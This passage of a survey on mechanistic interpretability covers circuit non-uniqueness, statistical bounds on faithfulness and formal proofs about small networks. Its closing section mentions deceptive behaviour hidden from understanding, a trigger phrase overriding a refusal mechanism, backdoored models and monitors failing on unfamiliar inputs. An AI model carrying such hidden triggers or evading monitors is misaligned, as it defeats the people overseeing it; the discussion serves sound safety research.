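Fewer neurons were often enough to change the preferred answer. For *The Lion King*, the smallest successful subset had four, seven or eight neurons, depending on the model. In 17 of the 28 successful cases, two subsets with no neuron in common each changed the answer. Such pairs were more common when the model's preference was weaker, appearing in 13 of 15 cases with a logit difference below 4 and in 4 of 13 cases with a difference above 4. Yavuz chose that cut-off after seeing some of the results and calls the comparison exploratory.

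These subsets needn't be rival explanations. Suppose that each of the 12 neurons lowers the logit difference by slightly more than 1. If the difference starts at 4, any four neurons will reverse it, so there are 495 minimal subsets, and many pairs of them don't overlap. If it starts at 7, reversing it takes seven neurons, and any two groups of seven must overlap. This would explain why non-overlapping subsets are rarer when the model is confident. The neurons' effects were in fact roughly additive, so a single statement about their sum may account for most of the successful subsets.

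Another of Yavuz's experiments shows how little such a group may explain. Setting 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B to zero lowered the model's preference for the right capital city by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' activations with those from questions about other capitals changed almost nothing. The model needed a nearly constant signal from these neurons, and Yavuz found no sign that it carried information about the particular question.

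### How often the conclusion changes

Different circuits might still lead researchers to the same conclusion. Mahale (2026) tested this in *Explanation Multiplicity* on the IOI task in GPT-2 small, using 15,840 combinations of search method, ablation, metric, prompts and other settings already used in published code. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit. Mahale used a fixed rule to turn each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file under the EU's AI Act. Each statement records whether the behaviour comes mainly from early, middle or late layers, and whether few or many components produce it.

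The flip rate is the chance that two random combinations lead to different statements. If n_c of the N combinations lead to statement c, then

flip rate = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / N(N − 1)

| Comparison | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| All combinations that produced a circuit | 73.2% |
| Same metric | 59.4% |
| Same circuit size | 27.5% |
| Same circuit size, with random circuits | 42.3% |

The most common statement, at 41%, was that the behaviour came from many components, mainly in early layers. The next, at 28%, was that it came from a few components, mainly in late layers. These are opposite accounts of the same model. Changing the random sample of prompts made little difference, so collecting more samples wouldn't resolve the conflict.

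However, the 73% flip rate includes many circuits that no careful researcher would report. A third had only ten edges, and average accuracy at different sizes ranged from 51% to 95%. Comparing circuits of the same size gives a more realistic rate, but it is still high. Even this rate may be too favourable, because it includes very large circuits that all received the same statement, as did random circuits of that size.

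### One mechanism or several

Makou and colleagues found structurally different circuits for copying common and rare tokens, but argue that such circuits often carry out the same computation. Edges found with only one group of tokens improved accuracy on the other groups 81–97% as much as on that group. Swapping internal activations between groups also gave no reliable evidence of different computations. To check that their analysis could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to use a memorised rule after another. The analysis found the difference in the six models that used different components for the two rules.

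Their results also show that the edges common to every circuit are a poor guide to the mechanism. Those edges alone recovered only 14–71% of the circuits' accuracy, depending on the model. In the larger models, the core shared by most token groups recovered far more.

Mahale replies that the circuits in his study can't be interchangeable, because they get different prompts right. Two circuits agreed on whether they were right or wrong on 60% of prompts, but chance alone would produce almost as much agreement. He measured this with Cohen's kappa:

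κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Here it was 0.015, and it stayed below 0.05 at every circuit size.

This reply is weaker than it seems. Circuits that are right about half the time may be guessing, in which case their answers wouldn't agree beyond chance. Kappa also gives little information about very accurate circuits. Two circuits that are each right on 95% of prompts, with unrelated mistakes, agree on 90.5% of prompts but have a kappa of 0. Yet they could carry out the same computation and differ only in the noise that pruning introduced.

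Each finding could be right about the circuits it covers. Makou and colleagues found their main circuits with one method and one threshold per model, though they checked their result with two other search methods and with nearby thresholds. The main circuits kept most of the model's accuracy. Mahale, by contrast, deliberately varied almost everything. A better test of his claim would select circuits with similar, high accuracy and check whether they respond alike to the same interventions.

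### Reporting a circuit that may have rivals

Researchers disagree about how much non-uniqueness matters. If an explanation is supposed to identify the mechanism a network uses, a test is inadequate when several incompatible explanations pass it. Méloux and colleagues note that people tend to expect one coherent explanation and may not feel they understand something without it. On this view, a researcher should report "a circuit" instead of "the circuit", repeat the search with other prompts and settings, and publish how closely the results agree. Mahale proposes listing the defensible settings in advance and reporting the share that leads to the most common conclusion. The loosest standard he considers requires 80% agreement, twice what the IOI circuits reached.

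A more pragmatic view is that it is fine to have several explanations if they predict and control the network equally well. Physicists use both Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which describe the world differently but predict the same measurements. This view works for explanations that differ only in wording, like the paired XOR formulas, but not for the two readings of neuron S, which predict different results for the same patch. A researcher who takes this view has to specify the interventions whose results the explanation is meant to predict, then look for one for which the remaining explanations predict different results, and run it.

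Others would add criteria to narrow the set of explanations. Simplicity is an obvious candidate, but Méloux and colleagues found that it didn't single out one explanation in their networks, and they doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject an explanation. Favoring simplicity could also mislead, since the three-edge IOI circuit is very simple but probably works differently from the intact model.

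Stricter tests of behaviour look more useful. Chen and colleagues ran a search method called Edge Pruning several times on the IOI task. When circuits only had to favour the right name, the least similar pair shared 6.4% of its edges. When they had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next token, the figure rose to 34%. Testing circuits on different prompts can also rule out those that rely on a quirk of the original ones. For example, a circuit that always chooses the first name will fail when the right name comes second.

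A researcher who relies on such criteria should choose them before the search and report how many of the discovered circuits satisfy each criterion. If only one circuit does, that is evidence against the other discovered circuits, but not against circuits the search missed.

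## What a complete causal account would require

Stricter criteria narrow down the explanations that a search has found, but the strongest claim about a mechanism is that nothing else in the network contributes to the behaviour. This claim covers parts of the network that nobody has examined. To support it, a researcher needs a reason to extend the results from the tested cases to all the others, such as random sampling or a mathematical proof.

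### What a test leaves out

Wang and colleagues tested the IOI circuit more thoroughly than most, yet each choice they made left some cases out.

| Choice | What the tests covered | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Sentences from 15 templates, each with one repeated name | A head that helps only in questions, or only when there are three names to choose from |
| Output | The difference between the two names' scores | A component that makes the model output a name at all, since it raises both scores equally |
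| Units | Whole attention heads, with the MLPs left running | Two unrelated functions inside one head, or the MLPs' share of the work |
| Interventions | Average activations from sentences with no repeated name | Anything those sentences have in common with the original ones, such as their grammar |
| Combinations | Single heads and groups of heads with the same role | A group that cuts across the roles and matters only as a whole |

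Researchers can narrow any of these gaps, but closing them all together isn't feasible. Noising every pair of GPT-2 small's heads on 1,000 prompts, with three kinds of ablation, would take about 31 million runs and still leave out every group of three. Gradient estimates need less compute, but Zhang and Wang point out that estimates for single components omit a term, δᵢᵀHᵢⱼδⱼ, that arises when components i and j are patched together. The number of calculations needed to measure these terms grows with the square of the number of components, and the terms still cover only pairs.

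Patching everything outside the circuit at once takes a single run per prompt, but it measures only the net effect. If one omitted head raises the logit difference by 1 and another lowers it by 1, the joint patch may leave the logit difference unchanged.

### Rare behaviour and sampling

An average score can't support the claim that nothing else contributes, because rare behaviour hardly changes the average. Suppose scrubbing an omitted mechanism raises the loss by 10 on one input in a million. The mean loss rises by 0.00001. If the losses on individual inputs have a standard deviation of 1, the average over n inputs has a standard error of 1/√n, so the researcher would need 10 billion inputs to bring the standard error down to the size of the change. Comparing the losses input by input removes most of this noise, but the sample still has to include an affected input. A random sample of 3,000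 has a 0.3% chance of including one.

Counting failures gives a more useful bound. Suppose a researcher draws n interventions at random, and the explanation predicts the result correctly every time. If the true failure rate is q, the probability of seeing no failures is (1 − q)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

With 3,000 interventions and no failures, the researcher can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. To lower the bound to one in a million, they would need about 3 million interventions without a failure. At a failure rate of 0.1%, a model that handles 100 million requests a day would depart from the explanation on 100,000 of them.

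The bound also applies only to cases drawn the same way as the researcher's sample. In the network that needs six of ten components, noising up to four of them never changes the answer. A million such tests would give a tight bound for those cases but no information about noising five. The same limit applies to inputs, because a phrase that occurs in one ordinary prompt in a million may occur in every prompt an attacker sends.

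### Making the bounds rigorous

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, turns this reasoning into a general procedure. The researcher first declares which inputs and interventions the claim is about, and how often each should occur. The reported score is then an estimate of

θ = E[Y(X, I)]

where X is a random input, I is a random intervention, and Y is a score between 0 and 1. IIA fits this form directly. A normalised patching effect fits it after the researcher replaces values below 0 with 0 and values above 1 with 1.

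If the researcher fixes the number of runs in advance, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95% confidence interval of

estimate ± √(log 40 / 2n)

For 3,000 runs, the interval is ±2.5 percentage points. It is this wide because it has to hold for any scores between 0 and 1. When every score is either 0 or 1, as with IIA, the researcher can instead use an exact binomial interval, which is much narrower if there are no failures.

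Researchers often watch the results come in and stop when they look convincing. This makes an ordinary confidence interval invalid, because every look is another chance to stop on a lucky result. Asiaee uses confidence sequences, which are intervals that hold at every stopping point simultaneously. One version divides the allowed 5% chance of error among all possible numbers of runs, giving n runs a share of 6/(π²n²) so that the shares add up to 1. After 3,000 runs, the interval is ±5.8 points instead of ±2.5.

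A second version works like a series of bets against each possible value of θ. The researcher rejects a value if the bettor multiplies their money by 20 betting against it, because the chance of this ever happening with the correct value is at most 5%. When the scores vary little, this takes far fewer runs than Hoeffding's method. For a 13-head IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, the betting method took 102 runs to certify that restoring the circuit recovers at least 90% of the behaviour, while Hoeffding's took 1,875.

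But a circuit with only three heads, all name movers, passed the same 90% test after 110 runs. Its estimated recovery was 96.4%, compared with 97.2% for the 13 heads. Nobody thinks that three name movers are the whole mechanism. Restoring them works because their clean activations already include the results of earlier steps. The certificate is valid for recovery, but high recovery doesn't imply that a circuit is complete.

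The result of a test depends just as much on the declared interventions. Asiaee also tested simplified versions of a network that recognises handwritten digits, including one that kept 256 of the 512 units in a hidden layer. When each of those 256 units had a 10% chance of being swapped, about 26 changed at once and the simplified network agreed with the original 99.0% of the time. With a 50% chance, about 128 changed at once and agreement fell to 68.9%. Neither figure is a more correct measure of the explanation than the other.

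The procedure also lets researchers search for failures without biasing the score. Suppose an intervention has a probability of 1 in 1,000 under the declared scheme, and a search that looks for failures picks it 1 time in 10. If the search chooses 30% of the interventions, this one comes up with probability

0.7 × 0.001 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.0307

so the researcher sees it about 31 times as often as before and counts each occurrence as about 1/31 of a case. This helps with rare failures, provided the researcher has some idea where to look. Asiaee found that it can slow down the certification of a good explanation, which took 131 runs instead of 64 in one case.

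Asiaee states that the method solves an estimation problem. It can show how well an explanation scores on a specified test, but not whether the test captures the network's causal structure.

### Compact proofs

A proof can cover every input, including rare ones. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses explanations of small transformers to prove lower bounds on their accuracy. Such a proof has to hold for the worst values that the unexplained parts of a network could take, whereas causal scrubbing gives those parts random values.

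The transformers take four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each has one layer with a single attention head, no MLP, and roughly 8,300 parameters. The explanation is that the head attends mostly to the largest number and copies it. On average, a number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number that is smaller by one.

The model has 64⁴ ≈ 16.8 million possible inputs, so it can be run on all of them. This proves its exact accuracy without explaining anything. The explanation makes shorter proofs possible. An attention head averages its inputs, so a mixture of wrong numbers can't cause an error if none of them would do so alone. This means it is enough to check sequences with at most three different numbers. The table gives average results for 151 models.

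| Proof | Operations | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 141 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only sequences with up to three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the explanation of where the head attends as well | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Simplify another part, with a crude bound on the error | 2 million | 0.0003% |

The models in the last row are as accurate as those in the first. The proof fails because it has to assume that small unexplained errors combine in the worst possible way. Gross and colleagues found that when they approximated several matrices separately, the worst-case error of the product was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors stay small in practice.

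In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) applied the method to small networks that learn to combine rearrangements of objects, which two earlier studies had explained differently. They trained 100 networks with one hidden layer on the 120 rearrangements of five objects and proposed a third explanation that unifies the other two. The proof procedure builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. It then compares that network's margin, the gap between the right answer's score and the next highest, with an upper limit on how much smaller the margin could be in the real network. If the margin is 5 and could be at most 3 smaller in the real network, the real network must also give the right answer.

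The new explanation gave a proven lower bound on accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks, and a bound of 0% for about half. In many of the failed cases, the researchers found that the network departed from their explanation. One of the earlier explanations gave a bound of 0% for every network. Checking a network took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for running every input.

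Intervention experiments had not exposed that weakness. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues repeated an earlier study's interventions on a network for which that study's explanation couldn't be right, and the results again favoured the explanation. They conclude that interventions can provide strong evidence against an explanation but weaker evidence for it, whereas a tight proof is strong evidence for one. A failed proof is weak evidence against an explanation, since the proof may have been too pessimistic.

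A tight bound comes closer than any sampled test to showing that nothing else contributes, because it limits the combined effect of everything the explanation omits, across all inputs. But it limits only the effect on accuracy. If the proven accuracy is 95%, the omitted parts could still change any scores that don't affect the answer, and could determine the answer on up to 5% of inputs. The bound is also evidence for the explanation only if the proof is short, since running the model on every input gives a perfect bound without any explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore measures accuracy by the tightness of the bound and simplicity by the length of the proof.

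### Larger models and the unexplained remainder

Gross and colleagues had to write their proofs by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) proposes a way to generate them from a crosscoder, a separately trained network that describes the activations in many layers with one set of features. The main experiments used a 33-million-parameter language model that writes simple stories. The method gave a useful bound within an MLP layer but none for the whole model.

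The proof bounds the error layer by layer:

error after a layer ≤ K × error before it + new error in the layer

where K is the most by which the layer can magnify a difference. Suppose each of 12 layers adds an error of 0.01. If K is 1, the bound at the end is 0.12. If K is 2, it is 0.01 × (2¹² − 1) ≈ 41, which would be far too large to prove anything.

Much of the new error comes from interactions between features. The proof treats each neuron as if only its strongest feature mattered, but on average that feature supplies only 30% of the total input from features, measured in absolute values. Changing how the crosscoder was trained raised this share to 60% while barely reducing how accurately it described the activations. Error also comes from what the features leave out. Replacing activations with the crosscoder's description preserved over 90% of the first MLP layer's contribution to performance,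 but only 13% of the last one's.

Anthropic's attribution graphs, introduced in 2025, show such a remainder explicitly. A graph traces a model's answer to one prompt back through learned features. The features only approximate the model's activations, so the graph also includes error nodes for the part they miss. If the features contribute 3 to a logit difference of 4 and the error nodes contribute 1, the contributions add up to the full difference, but the features explain only three-quarters of it. The graph shows how large the unexplained part is, but that part could be harmless noise or a separate mechanism.

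### Circuits with proven guarantees

In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) prove that a circuit matches the full network over a continuous range of inputs. They give the circuit and the network the same image, and a verification program calculates whether any small change to that image could make their outputs differ by more than a set tolerance. On four small vision tasks, they compare this method with an ordinary search that checks only sampled images. The components are neurons in the handwritten-digit task. In the other tasks, they are filters, which detect patterns in an image.

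| Task | Components, ordinary search | Circuits that stay faithful over the whole range | Components, proven circuit | Time per proven circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

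All the proven circuits stay faithful over the range, and they need at most about three extra components on average. The ordinary search took less than a second per circuit.

Hadad and colleagues do the same for interventions. They consider every combination of values that the components outside the circuit can take over a range of inputs, instead of setting those components to zero or their mean. Between 33% and 63% of the circuits found with zero or mean ablation passed this test, depending on the task and the ablation. This addresses the objection that a circuit may be faithful under only one kind of ablation, although the guarantee covers only a chosen range.

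They also show that a search that removes one component at a time can stop too early. Suppose a network combines its components with XOR and the right answer is the second input. One component holds the second input, and two others both hold the first. A circuit with all three is correct because the two copies of the first input cancel. Removing only one copy makes the output wrong, so the search stops, although removing both would leave a smaller correct circuit.

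This can't happen if adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. Hadad and colleagues prove that their combined guarantee has this property under two conditions. The range of interventions must include the range of inputs, and activations from different inputs must combine freely without leaving the allowed set. The second condition is demanding because, as Grant and colleagues found, mixing the coordinates of natural activations usually produces states outside the natural region.

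When the property holds, researchers can also establish a minimum circuit size without testing every circuit. They look for small groups of components from which every faithful circuit must include at least one. If A alone is one such group and B and C form another, every faithful circuit must contain A and either B or C, or both, so it has at least two components. But the smallest circuit is incomplete, because it leaves out redundant components that also take part.

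### Rebuilding a model to make it provable

*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that compact proofs and provable circuit discovery still work only on small models, and that neither identifies a unique true circuit. Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, tries to reach a larger scale by changing the model. He verified circuits in a transformer with about 8,000 parameters for two tasks, choosing the right closing quotation mark and choosing the right closing bracket, on all 128 inputs for each.

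The GPT-2-sized version needed much more preparation. Somani used a simpler form of attention, removed the normalisation layers, replaced the relevant attention heads with short programs, and retrained only the parts that read those programs' results. The finished quotation-mark circuit has three edges. It gives the right answer on all 1,280 chosen prompts, and the answer stays the same under any sufficiently small change to the final activations. Running the circuit on every prompt would establish the first result, but the second needs the proof because it covers infinitely many changes.

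Somani states that he verified the rebuilt model, not the original, and that he doesn't claim to have ruled out redundant mechanisms. Two of his results suggest why ruling them out would be hard. In the small transformer, he first replaced an attention head with a program and retrained the model in the ordinary way. The model recovered its behaviour almost perfectly, but it had learned to bypass the program. In the larger model, circuits with few heads were nearly always right on the bracket task, but only a circuit with all 144 heads was exactly right on new prompts.

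### Is completeness the right aim?

The case for completeness comes mainly from AI safety. Barez and colleagues warn that deceptive behaviour may go undetected in models that nobody understands, and that safety guarantees based on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly. A list of known mechanisms, however accurate, can't rule out hidden behaviour. For example, a model with a known mechanism for refusing dangerous requests may have another that overrides it when a particular phrase appears.

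No method has come close to completeness in a large language model. The best proofs concern models with thousands of parameters, and the bounds already become useless for a whole model with 33 million. This is consistent with Shlegeris's doubt that anyone can explain networks beyond toy models very faithfully. Supporters can reply that partial progress is useful too. A researcher who knows how much of a model's activity an explanation normally covers could look for inputs on which the unexplained part is unusually large. *Interactions between crosscoder features* reports early evidence of this kind, finding strong interactions between features in models trained to misbehave when the input contains a trigger.

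Others think partial findings are enough if they help with a practical task. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe a shift in 2025 towards "pragmatic interpretability", which judges methods by measurable results on proxy tasks rather than by how well they explain a model. A monitor that catches most harmful requests is useful even if nobody knows every route by which the model could produce a harmful answer. On this view, a researcher can skip the search for the last few components and compare the monitor with simpler alternatives.

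The weakness of this approach is that success on the proxy may not carry over. Joshi and colleagues cite cases in which a probe predicts a property accurately, but changing the model along the probe's direction doesn't reliably change its behaviour. In other cases, an ablation suppresses a behaviour on the test set, but the circuit fails on different data. For a monitor, failures on unfamiliar inputs could matter most.

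Joshi and colleagues would let researchers pursue either aim, as long as each claim is limited to what the evidence supports. Researchers should specify the quantity they measured, the interventions they allowed, and the explanations those interventions can't tell apart. The paper's example is a pair of iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet. Two explanations of a network may likewise be indistinguishable until someone tries the right intervention.

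They apply this to a model that refuses some requests. If a probe predicts refusals from a layer's activations, the researcher can claim only that the activations contain information about refusal. If changing those activations causes refusals, the researcher can claim that this intervention works under the conditions tested, but not that they have found "the" refusal mechanism or that the result will hold for new attacks. Claims about what would have happened on a particular prompt need even more evidence. A researcher can check some of them by rerunning the prompt with the change, but the result doesn't show what the same change would do on another prompt.

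For the IOI circuit, a claim in this form would be that 26 heads preserve 87% of GPT-2 small's average logit difference on sentences from 15 templates, when the MLPs keep running and the other heads' outputs are replaced with their averages. This claim is much narrower than saying the circuit is how the model identifies indirect objects, but other researchers can check it and know which conditions to change next. The approach gives people who want to rule out hidden behaviour a clear list of the evidence they lack, but no way to obtain it for a large model.
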